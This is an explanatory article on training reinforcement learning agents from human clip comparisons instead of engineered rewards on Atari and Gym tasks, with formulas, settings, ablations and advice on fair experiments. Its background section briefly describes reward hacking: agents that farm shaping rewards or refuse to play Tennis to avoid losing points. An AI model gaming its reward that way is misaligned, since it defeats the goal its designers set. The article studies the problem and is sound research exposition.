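# Reinforcement learning from human comparisons against engineered rewards on Atari and Gym tasks

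## Background: two ways to tell an agent what to do

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and after each action it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces this number, called an engineered reward, such as the score of an Atari game or a formula for a robot's forward speed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a reward learned from human comparisons can also work on these tasks. People watch pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and choose the better one. A neural network fitted to those choices, the reward model, then supplies the reward in place of the programmer's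 rule. On simulated robots, this method nearly matches the engineered reward with several hundred to about 1,400 comparisons, but on Atari it falls behind in many games even with several thousand.

### Observation, action, reward, return

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard set-up as a loop in which, at each step, the agent takes an action and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its next action from an observation. Usually the network gives every possible action a probability and the agent draws one at random, so it sometimes tries actions that currently have a low probability. An episode is a series of steps, such as one game from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over an episode. The learning algorithm adjusts the network to raise the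 average return.

In Pong the agent moves the right-hand paddle against a paddle that the game controls. Farama Foundation's reference page, *Pong*, gives the observation as a colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels and lists six joystick actions. The reward is the change in score from one frame to the next, as is usual in the Atari benchmark that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. The agent gets +1 when the ball passes the opponent, −1 when the ball passes its own paddle, and 0 otherwise. Play stops when one side has 21 points, so the return is between −21 and +21. Nearly all steps bring a reward of zero, and the stroke that wins a point comes many frames before the point does, so it takes a great many games to learn which moves helped.

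Because rewards arrive late, most algorithms train on a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. Christiano and colleagues used γ = 0.99 on Atari, so a point earned 100 steps later counts for about 0.37 of a point now. Discounting is used for training, but the Atari scores that people quote are undiscounted totals.

In Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged robot has to run to the right and receives a reward at every step. According to Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, the agent observes 17 numbers (positions, angles and velocities of the body parts) and sets six torques, one for each driven joint, between −1 and 1. Its reward is the forward speed in metres per second minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. A step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a robot that moves 0.25 metres in one step with all six joints at full torque receives 5 − 0.6 = 4.4. At that pace,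 the return over the standard episode of 1,000 steps would be about 4,400. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalty from their version because torque isn't visible in a video clip.

### Why ask people instead

Both of these rewards fit in a line of code. Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of goals that do not. It is unclear what function of the robot's sensors the reward should be, even though anyone can see whether the table is clean. In their own demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour that people recognise at once but that is awkward to capture in a formula.

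An agent can also exploit a reward formula. If the reward comes only with success, the agent may never find it, so programmers add reward shaping, which is extra reward for steps towards the goal. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that shaping makes the reward easier to exploit, because an agent can collect the intermediate rewards and never reach the goal. This is called reward hacking, where the reward goes up while the performance that the programmer wanted gets worse. Something similar can happen even when the reward is just the game score. When Bellemare and colleagues ran simple learners on 55 Atari games, the best policy in Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis was to do nothing, since a player who refuses to play loses no points. Tennis needed a time limit because an agent could otherwise refuse to serve for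 ever.

Demonstrations, recordings of a person performing the task, are an older way to avoid the problem. The agent can copy them, or an algorithm can infer from them what reward the person was pursuing. But someone has to be able to perform the task, and few people could control a many-jointed robot with a body unlike their own. Kaufmann and colleagues add that agents trained this way struggle to outperform the demonstrator. Judging a performance is easier than producing one. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the labeller to a sports coach, whose comments can help an athlete perform at a level the coach could not reach.

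Kaufmann and colleagues report an ongoing dispute over how far human judgement solves the problems with reward formulas, since an agent may also learn to exploit labellers' mistakes. The case for comparisons is strongest where people can reliably recognise success but nobody can write a formula for it.

Human comparisons are much scarcer than game scores. Christiano and colleagues' labellers took three to five seconds over an average comparison. The Atari emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, so in four seconds it can produce 24,000 frames, nearly seven minutes of play, with a score for each one. The 2017 Atari agents trained for 50 million steps, which at 15 steps per second of play is more than 900 hours. For each game, people made about 5,500 comparisons between two 25-step clips, so they judged at most 275,000 steps, or about half of one per cent of the total. A comparison also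 gives less information than a score, because it ranks two clips without showing how much better one was or which moment decided it. The reward model has to fill in the rest by assigning a number to every step that nobody looked at.

### Before 2017

Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning from relative judgements to two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, who proposed it independently in 2011. Before that, most work on human feedback had people reward, advise or criticise the agent directly. The early systems that learned from relative judgements worked only at a small scale.

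Wilson and colleagues (2012) asked for comparisons between pairs of short stretches of behaviour, much as later became standard. As Christiano and colleagues describe that work, it assumed that the reward was the distance to some unknown target policy, which was itself a linear function of hand-coded features, meaning quantities that a programmer had chosen in advance as relevant. The answers came from the same statistical model that the method assumed, not from people, which made the test an easy one. Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014) fitted a reward to comparisons and then optimised it, as Christiano and colleagues later did. Their tasks were small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, again with hand-coded features, and their labellers compared whole trajectories, from the beginning of an attempt to the end.

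Christiano and colleagues used the same basic method on a larger scale. They replaced hand-coded features with neural networks, so the reward model could handle raw Atari screens and robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Labellers compared short clips instead of whole trajectories, which helped the team gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, in less than ten times the human time. The agent also kept training while the labellers worked. In some earlier systems, it learned only during episodes that a trainer was watching, which rules out any task that needs a thousand hours of play. Most of the labels came from contractors who had a short description of the task and no knowledge of the algorithm.

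### The benchmark tasks

The Arcade Learning Environment wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, so that a program can send joystick movements and receive screens and score changes. Bellemare and colleagues wanted varied tasks made by an independent party, to avoid experimenter bias. This matters when comparing rewards because the scores were meant to entertain human players, and nobody tuned them to be easy for an algorithm to learn from. Christiano and colleagues used seven games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

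Atari results from different papers are often not comparable. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) shows how much evaluation methods had diverged within a few years. Pong alone has several standard versions. In some, the emulator repeats the previous action a quarter of the time instead of executing the one the agent chose, and in others it never does.

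OpenAI Gym, which Brockman and colleagues released in 2016, put the Atari games and a set of simulated robots behind one interface, with version numbers that change whenever a task does. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes its maintained successor. Christiano and colleagues used eight of the robot tasks, which run on the MuJoCo physics engine. Five are about movement (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant), one has an arm reach for a dot, and two ask the agent to balance a single or a double pendulum. All eight rewards are simple functions of positions, distances and velocities (polynomials of degree two at most). Christiano and colleagues concede that a much simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks alone. Good results on the robots are therefore somewhat weaker evidence than they look, at least about goals that are hard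 to write as a formula.

Work on comparisons also uses two later suites. The DeepMind Control Suite (2018) is another collection of MuJoCo tasks and includes its own running cheetah, which MotrixLab's *Half-Cheetah Robot* describes as also having six driven joints. In Meta-World (2020), a simulated robot arm does tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Each suite has its own reward formulas, so returns cannot be compared across suites.

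### The learning algorithms

Any reward still needs an algorithm that turns it into a policy. The main division is between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. An on-policy algorithm updates the network only with experience from the current policy, then discards that experience. An off-policy algorithm stores past steps in a replay buffer and keeps learning from them after the policy has changed. Kaufmann and colleagues write that on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training gets more out of each step.

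Several of these algorithms are actor-critics. An actor-critic, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains, learns a policy together with an estimate of the return to expect from each state, and uses the estimate to make the updates less noisy. Five names recur in the experiments:

- DQN (off-policy), from *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), estimates the return that would follow each possible action and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.
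- A3C (on-policy), from Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is an actor-critic that runs many copies of the agent in parallel. A2C is the same thing with the copies in step.
- TRPO (on-policy), from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), limits how far a single update can move the policy. It pays for this in heavy computation and, as Sun and Ellis (2023) note in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies*, in a large number of fresh samples.
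- PPO (on-policy), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), gets a similar effect more cheaply: once an action's probability has moved a set distance from its old value, pushing it further earns nothing.
- SAC (off-policy), short for soft actor-critic, is an actor-critic that learns from a replay buffer.

Christiano and colleagues used A2C for the Atari games and TRPO for the robot tasks. They wanted methods that could cope with a changing reward, because they kept updating the reward model as new comparisons came in.

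### What counts as matching

Atari and Gym tasks already have engineered rewards, which experimenters can use to measure how well an agent learns from comparisons. They hide the reward from the agent during training, then add up how much of it the agent's behaviour would have earned. They also train a true-reward baseline, in which the same algorithm learns directly from the engineered reward. To help separate human error from the limits of the method, they can replace the person comparing clips with a simulated labeller, a program that prefers the clip with the larger total engineered reward.

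An agent trained on comparisons matches the engineered reward when its final return, measured in engineered reward, is about level with the baseline's. It falls behind when its final return is clearly lower, and it beats the engineered reward when its final return is higher. Christiano and colleagues set no numerical cut-off and relied on the learning curves, so close cases are a matter of judgement. Learning speed is a separate question from the final level, as Brockman and colleagues insist for benchmarks in general. On Seaquest, for example, agents with simulated labels eventually came near the baseline but took longer.

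Christiano and colleagues aimed only to match a baseline trained directly on the reward used for evaluation. An agent trained on human comparisons can still beat that baseline, because a learning algorithm does not always find the best policy for its reward. In Enduro, a driving game, random exploration seldom gets the agent past another car, so the A3C baseline learned little from the score. Human labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their choices outscored the baseline.

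A higher return is only as meaningful as the reward formula behind it. For example, an agent that stands still in Tennis can earn a respectable return. The backflipping robot had no engineered reward, so Christiano and colleagues judged it by eye and published the video.

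## How an agent is trained from comparisons, step by step

The method trains two neural networks, the policy and the reward model, at the same time. The system that Christiano and colleagues built runs three processes in parallel. In the first, the agent plays and learns from the reward model's output. In the second, a labeller compares clips of the agent's play. The third fits the reward model to the labeller's answers and sends the updated model back to the agent.

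### One round of the loop

On Atari, a run begins with an untrained policy that moves the joystick more or less at random. Labellers compare 500 pairs of clips from this play, and the program goes through their answers 200 times to give the reward model a start. Then the policy begins to learn, and this cycle repeats for 50 million steps:

1. The policy plays, and the program cuts clips of 25 steps (1.7 seconds) out of its play.
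2. The program picks pairs of clips to show.
3. A labeller watches both clips and answers left, right, tie or can't tell.
4. The program adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the answers better.
5. The reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of the reward that the model now gives.

The instructions told contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. An agent got no credit for having more lives left or having reached a later level. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, contractors were to treat its play as average. Before labelling an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes, because short clips often don't show what a game is about.

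Telling labellers to ignore everything outside the clip fits the mathematical model, which assumes that their choices depend on the total reward within each clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats this as one of several possible accounts. Another is that people choose by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done. When the experimenters steered people towards the total-reward rule, the rewards fitted to their answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those fitted to a control group's answers. This was true at every data set size except the largest, where the two groups did equally well. The wording of the instructions probably deserves as much care as the network, at least when labels are few.

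### From choices to rewards

The program stores each pair of clips with two weights, μ(1) and μ(2), that record the labeller's answer. The weights are 1 and 0 if she preferred clip 1, 0 and 1 if she preferred clip 2, and 0.5 each for a tie. The program discards any pair of clips she could not judge.

To learn from these answers, the program needs a rule that turns rewards into a predicted choice. Write r̂(o, a) for the number that the reward model gives to an observation o and an action a. Let S₁ be the sum of these numbers over all the steps of clip 1, and S₂ the sum over clip 2. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers clip 1 is

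P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)),

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, to the power x. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and estimates scores from paired comparisons. Dividing top and bottom by exp(S₁) gives P = 1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁)), so only the difference between the sums counts. Chess ratings work the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues do not discount within a clip, which amounts to assuming that the labeller doesn't care whether the good moment comes early or late in it.

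The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the prediction fits the answer. For one comparison it is

loss = −μ(1) ln P − μ(2) ln(1 − P),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The total loss is the sum over all stored comparisons, and training changes the network's weights to make it smaller.

Since the loss depends only on the sums, a comparison raises the output equally for every step of the preferred clip and lowers it equally for every step of the other. Decisive moments stand out only over many comparisons. In Pong, a ball slipping past the opponent appears mostly in preferred clips, so the increases for that image add up, but a ball crossing the middle of the screen appears in both preferred and rejected clips, so the increases and decreases largely cancel.

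### A worked example, with mistakes and ties

Suppose the reward model's outputs add up to 2.0 over clip 1 and 1.0 over clip 2. Then exp(2.0) = 7.389 and exp(1.0) = 2.718, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers clip 1 is P = 7.389 / 10.107 = 0.731. If the labeller picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If she picks clip 2, it is −ln 0.269 = 1.313.

People sometimes press the wrong key or misread a clip, even when the difference is plain. The formula leaves no room for this, because P approaches 1 as the gap between the sums grows, and an answer the other way then becomes nearly impossible. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, who extended the method, write the correction out as

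P′ = 0.9P + 0.05.

The 0.05 accounts for random answers, which favour clip 1 half the time. In the example, P′ = 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708. The loss becomes −ln 0.708 = 0.345 if the labeller picks clip 1 and 1.231 if she picks clip 2.

The correction has little effect when the gap is 1 but a large effect when it is 5. At a gap of 5, an answer that contradicts the prediction gives a loss of 5.01 under the plain formula and 2.88 under the corrected one, and no gap can raise the corrected loss above −ln 0.05 = 3.00. The gradient on the two sums shrinks even more, to about a ninth of what it would be without the correction, so a few mistaken answers can't pull the model away from hundreds of consistent ones. However, even a perfect prediction of a clear choice now has a loss of at least −ln 0.95 = 0.051.

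For a tie, both weights are 0.5 and the loss is −½ ln P −½ ln(1 − P), or −½ ln[P(1 − P)]. The product P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5, where it is 0.25, so the loss for a tie is never below −½ ln 0.25 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The correction does not move this minimum, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5. If the labeller had called the example a tie, the loss with the correction would have been 0.788, and training would have pushed the two sums closer together.

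As Ibarz and colleagues point out, the lowest possible average loss depends on the share of ties, so anyone reading a training curve needs to allow for them. If 40% of the answers are ties, the average loss cannot fall below 0.28, however good the reward model is. Ties are common with a simulated labeller in games where points are rare, because often neither clip contains any. Christiano and colleagues found that the model still learned a good deal from ties as long as there weren't too many.

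### What the policy receives

The program rescales the model's output, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then uses it as it would a reward from the game. Comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point, because both clips have the same length, so adding 3 to the reward of every step would raise their totals equally and change no prediction. (A constant bonus would matter if the agent could end an episode early, but Christiano and colleagues removed such endings.) The outputs are also not in game points. The program shifts them to an average of zero and sets their standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, to 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari.

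A standard deviation of 0.05 let Christiano and colleagues keep the Atari learning settings that already worked with the game score. This is plausible for a game score, since the reward in a game that gives only one point every 400 steps has about the same standard deviation. Ibarz and colleagues, using a different learning algorithm, settled on the same value by experiment and call it important for stable training.

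Because the reward keeps changing, a policy whose actions have become almost fixed under an old reward may never try the ones that would earn more under the new reward. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues therefore added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of actions random. This bonus was the only setting of the learning algorithms that they adjusted.

Ibarz and colleagues instead froze the reward model for 100,000 steps of play, then collected labels and retrained it, and repeated this cycle 500 times. Their algorithm was off-policy, so it recomputed an old step's reward each time it drew that step from the replay buffer.

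### The settings and the reasons for them

Christiano and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Robot tasks | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the reward model | Observation and action | Last 4 screens, 84 × 84 pixels each |
| Reward model | 2 layers of 64 units | 4 convolutional layers of 16 filters, then 64 units |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 steps) |
| Comparisons before the policy learns | A quarter of the total | 500 |
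| Labelling rate after T frames, in proportion to | 2 million / (T + 2 million) | 5 million / (T + 5 million) |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 1 | 0.05 |
| Learning algorithm | TRPO | A2C, 16 parallel copies |
| Discount γ | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 (Swimmer 0.001) | 0.01 |

Without the 500 early comparisons, the reward model would have random weights and give meaningless rewards, and the policy might learn something from those rewards that it could never unlearn. The agent also needs new labels as it reaches new situations. A beginner at Pong rarely wins a point, for example, so its early clips show little of what winning looks like. An agent whose labels all came at the start did poorly.

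The falling rate is a compromise between these two needs. On Atari, the labelling rate falls to half its initial value by 5 million frames. Over 50 million steps, such a schedule puts half of the later labels into the first 12 million. With human labellers, the schedule was only approximate because contractors worked at uneven speeds. The Atari program also trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones carried enough weight. In a run with 5,500 comparisons, the oldest 2,500 were no longer used by the end.

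Most of the other precautions guard against overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and predicts new ones badly. The risk is considerable here because the Atari program stored at most 3,000 labels and reused them many times. It typically processed one label for every ten steps of play, or about 5 million over a full run, which amounts to more than 1,600 passes through the stored labels. Two standard remedies are dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights.

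Too much regularisation stops the network from learning, so Christiano and colleagues adjusted the L2 penalty during training. They held out a fraction 1/e of the comparisons, about 37%, and aimed to keep the loss on these between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest. In the version that Ibarz and colleagues describe, the penalty starts at 0.0001. It grows by 0.1% per training step while the held-out loss is more than 50% above the training loss, and shrinks at the same rate while the gap is less than 10%. The experimenter doesn't have to tune the penalty for each game, but the network never trains on the held-out labels.

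Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models instead of one. Each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared twice and others not at all. The program rescaled each model's output separately and averaged the results, which smooths out the quirks of any single network. It also used the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show the labeller. It drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the labeller's answer, and sent the pairs on which the predictions differed most. If the three predictions for a pair are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the answer will correct at least one model, whereas if all three are 0.9, it will probably add little information.

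### What happened when parts were removed

An ablation removes one part of a system to test what that part contributes. Christiano and colleagues ran their ablations with simulated labels only. They used 700 labels per run on the robot tasks, averaging over five runs, and about 5,500 per run on Atari, averaging over three. A simulated labeller makes no mistakes, so these experiments cannot show how much the 10% allowance for random answers helps when people do the labelling.

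**Choice of questions.** In some tasks, asking about the pairs on which the models disagree did worse than asking about random pairs. Ibarz and colleagues also found no gain over random pairs, and the extra models slowed their training, so they dropped the ensemble. In *Lessons learned reproducing a deep reinforcement learning paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes a side project to rebuild the system from the published description. In the notes to his code, *learning from human preferences*, he reports that training seemed to succeed more often with random clips in early experiments.

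Nobody has shown why, but Rahtz suggests that the rule may pick too many strange clips and too few ordinary ones, or that three networks measure uncertainty poorly. Christiano and colleagues themselves call the rule a crude approximation. Ideally, the program would choose the pair whose comparison is expected to improve the reward model most, but the networks can disagree about a pair whose comparison would improve it little. Random pairs are the safer default for someone setting up a comparison today, although newer selection methods may do better.

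The 2017 ablation without an ensemble also switched to random questions, because choosing questions by disagreement requires more than one model. The fair comparison is therefore with the three-model version that also used random questions. Christiano and colleagues concluded from early tests that the ensemble helped, but Ibarz and colleagues trained successful Atari agents without one.

*Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, reports that averaging 5 or 20 reward models that differed only in their starting weights did not help identify which steps deserved credit. This is a weaker version of the idea, because all those models saw the same data, whereas Christiano and colleagues gave each model a different sample. Still, the argument for using three times the computation looks weak.

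On the robot tasks, agents trained on comparisons of single frames did much worse than agents trained on the same number of comparisons of longer clips. Christiano and colleagues could not run this test on Atari, where the reward model needs several consecutive frames as input. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, labellers spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest length for which this was true.

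In one ablation, the simulated labeller gave the exact total reward of each clip instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Although a total carries more information, comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the size of the rewards varies a lot in those tasks, which makes exact totals harder to predict than choices between two clips. On Atari they had clipped the rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative. The two kinds of label gave quite different results from game to game, and neither was better overall.

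This is not evidence about scores from people, who would not know the exact totals. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people were much more consistent when comparing than when giving numerical scores, especially on the robot tasks.

### What goes wrong when someone builds it

OpenAI released code for the method as RL-Teacher. The system, including a web page for labelling but not the learning algorithms, takes fewer than 1,000 lines of Python. Its sample command for Reacher, in which an arm reaches for a dot, starts with 175 comparisons, a quarter of the 700 that Christiano and colleagues used.

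Short code can be hard to get right. Rahtz expected his reproduction to take three months, but it took about eight. Getting the code to work on a toy task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, took him four times as long as writing the first version.

The worst delay came from forgetting to normalise an input. The program feeds screens into two networks, the policy and the reward model, and Rahtz had not rescaled the pixels for the reward model. He took a couple of months to find the mistake. The reward model predicted the comparisons accurately all along, so the usual check did not reveal it, and he noticed only when he looked closely at the rewards themselves. An earlier clue was that training improved sharply when he fed in the difference between successive frames. This removes the static background, which should not have mattered so much if the inputs had been scaled properly.

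Dropout caused a stranger problem. The same network has to process both clips of a pair, but Rahtz's code switched off different units for each clip, so in effect it compared them with two different networks. When he corrected this, training stopped working altogether, although the prediction accuracy looked the same. He does not explain why. Both cases show that a reward model can predict choices well and still be bad to train on. The predicted choice depends only on which clip has the larger sum of rewards, whereas the policy reacts to the size and timing of each reward. It makes sense to plot the predicted reward over a whole episode alongside the accuracy. Rahtz also recommends logging the policy's entropy, the randomness of its choices, which showed him sooner than the return did whether training was making progress.

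Running the three processes in parallel causes problems of its own. Rahtz's program can drop clips when the labeller is busy, because the agent produces more than anyone could watch, but it must never drop an answer. If the agent has to wait for the labeller, it loses hours of training. Rahtz missed one bug in the parallel code for several months because its only symptom was a small, steady fall in frames per second.

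His system eventually learned Pong from simulated labels. It also learned to keep level with other cars in a modified version of Enduro, using about 500 initial human comparisons and some more during training. The Enduro run took about two and a half hours, including one hour for the initial labels. The system worked without the ensemble, L2 regularisation, the falling labelling rate or the allowance for random answers.

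Rahtz had left out the allowance because he could not see how to write it so that it would affect training. It does affect training when the correction is inside the logarithm, as in the formula from Ibarz and colleagues. The other omissions suggest that a first version can be simple, but the omitted parts may still be useful, since Pong is among the easier games and he did not try the ones on which the method struggles. He also doubts that the Enduro result reveals much about learning in general, because a person labels nearly every position a car can have on the road and the network may have memorised them.

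Chance made all of this harder to diagnose. When Rahtz repeated the dot task three times with settings that had worked before, only one run succeeded. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. With odds like these, one run is poor evidence of whether a change helped or the code has a bug. Pong took about ten hours on 16 processor cores, so testing each idea with three seeds took 480 core-hours. His bill for rented computers came to about $850.

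## How to set up a fair comparison with an engineered reward

A comparison with an engineered reward needs several groups of runs, or arms, that differ only in the source of the reward. The version of the task, the learning algorithm, the number of training steps and the measure of success should be the same in all of them. Christiano and colleagues ran one arm with the true reward as a baseline, one with simulated labels and one with human labels. A fourth arm is worth adding as a floor, which they did not report. It would train an agent on a reward that carries no information about the task, such as zero at every step or a random number.

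### What each arm isolates

| Arm | Source of the reward | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| True-reward baseline | The engineered reward, at every step | What the algorithm achieves when it has the formula |
| Simulated labels | A reward model fitted to a program's comparisons | Against the baseline: the effect of having few labels and an imperfect reward model |
| Human labels | A reward model fitted to people's comparisons | Against simulated labels: the effect of mistakes, inconsistency, uneven timing and different goals |
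| Floor | A constant or random number | How far the agent gets with no information about the goal |

The runs trained on human labels and on simulated labels need equal numbers of labels. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated ones. The two 700-label runs show the effect of using people, and the other two let a reader estimate how many simulated labels a human label is worth.

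The instructions to labellers can also cause a difference between agents trained on human labels and those trained on simulated labels. For the four-legged Ant, contractors had to put standing upright first and use speed to the right only as a tie-breaker. The engineered reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but this bonus was less useful, and the agent with human labels did significantly better than the one with simulated labels. The gap probably comes more from the advice in the instructions than from the labellers' skill. To isolate human error, an experimenter could give the simulated labeller the same priorities.

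Changing the learning algorithm can affect the score more than changing the reward. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced A2C with a version of DQN, again with simulated labels, the agent scored about 1,600 in Enduro, up from about 0 in 2017, and about 3,000 in BeamRider, down from 10,000. They used 6,800 labels and the 2017 runs used 5,500, which is unlikely to explain differences this large. A DQN agent trained on comparisons therefore needs a baseline from DQN trained on the engineered reward, not a published score from another algorithm.

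### Leaks to close

Even when the reward is withheld, the environment can reveal it. Atari games display the score on the screen, so a reward model that sees four successive screens could recover the engineered reward from the digits without learning anything about the game. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, where the player earns points in proportion to the car's speed.

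Ending episodes early also leaks information about the task, though less obviously. In the standard version of Hopper, a one-legged robot, the episode ends when the robot falls. Suppose the reward model has learned nothing and gives +1 at every step. A robot that falls after 100 steps collects 100, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 1,000, so the agent learns to stay up although no labeller asked for it. If the model instead gives −1 at every step, the agent learns to fall as fast as it can. With episodes of fixed length, the agent would learn nothing from either constant reward.

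In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two tiny tasks that expose this problem. In both, the agent can step back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. They tested three implementations of GAIL, a method that learns from demonstrations. Two matched the expert when the agent should continue but did worse than random when it should stop. The third succeeded only when the agent should stop. A good score on a task with early endings may therefore result from an incidental implementation detail.

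On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced early endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, which the agent had to learn about from comparisons. On Atari, the emulator still restarted a finished game, but the agent got no signal that it had lost a life or that the game was over, so it experienced one endless episode. The simulated labeller counted a penalty at the end of a game, except in Pong. Their appendix contradicts this account of the agent's episodes by listing "life loss ending an episode" among the standard Atari settings they used. Anyone who repeats the experiment has to choose one version and use it in every arm.

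Christiano and colleagues dropped the torque penalty because labellers cannot see torque. Keeping it would have made the comparison unfair in a different way, because a simulated labeller that adds up the full reward would have taken the penalty into account. In Half-Cheetah, an agent trained by people could have lost up to 600 points of return per episode to a penalty that its labellers could not have taught it to avoid.

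### Closing a leak can change the task

These changes affect what the agent learns, even with the engineered reward. In Seaquest, for instance, hiding the episode ends left the agent with too little reason to bring its submarine up for air. The baseline agents trained on the true reward should therefore play the modified version too. In Ibarz and colleagues' Seaquest results, agents trained on the true reward scored 12,400 and their own agents scored 500. They do not make clear whether the true-reward agents also played without episode ends. If they did not, part of that gap comes from the change to the task.

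Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) give a more extreme example in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on fixed recordings of Walker, a two-legged robot, and for some runs deleted the recorded steps in which it fell. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, one algorithm, CQL, scored 81.4 with the true reward on the original recordings. After the deletion, it scored 2.1 with the true reward and 2.0 with a reward of zero everywhere. Nearly the whole drop from 81.4 to 2.0 therefore came from deleting the falls, but someone who compared only those two scores would attribute it to the reward.

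Blacking out the on-screen score can distort the results if it is done inconsistently. Ibarz and colleagues accidentally blacked it out slightly differently in the human demonstrations than in the agent's own screens, and the agent's score fell to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

The standard Atari settings clip each reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so the baseline agent learns as if a 10-point target and a 100-point target were worth the same, but it is evaluated on the full score. An agent trained on human comparisons can therefore beat this baseline without beating the best agent that could be trained on the game score.

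### Training on fixed recordings

In the offline variant, the agent never acts during training. The experimenter starts with a fixed set of recordings, collects comparisons between clips from it, fits a reward model, and uses the model to label every recorded step with a reward. An offline learning algorithm then learns a policy from the labeled recordings. This is safe and takes few resources. However, some sets of recordings lead to good policies whatever the reward is, so the comparison can be misleading even though every arm learns from the same data.

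Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked 17 sets of recordings from D4RL, a standard collection. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the average reward of the whole set, and trained agents with an algorithm called AWR, averaging over three runs. These are four of the results:

| Recordings | True reward | Constant (average) | Zero | Random policy |
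|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| Maze, medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Maze, U-shaped | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |

("Medium" means a policy of middling skill in the first two rows and the size of the maze in the third.) To decide which recordings were fit for testing reward models, Shin and colleagues calculated

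loss = (true − best uninformed) / (true − worst uninformed),

where the uninformed scores are those in the last three columns. For Half-Cheetah this is 111.6 / 4,381.8, or 2.5%, and for the medium maze it is 86.3%. They kept sets with a loss of about 20% or more, which left five of the 17. Half-Cheetah with random recordings only just qualified, at 20.0%.

The same experiments show how misleading the other sets can be. On the Hopper recordings, a reward model fitted to simulated comparisons reached 93.6% of the true-reward score, counting the random policy as zero. A constant reward reached 103.6% on the same scale, so the comparisons appear to have contributed nothing. On the medium maze, the reward model reached 86.4% and the constant reward did worse than a random policy, so the comparisons clearly helped the agent learn.

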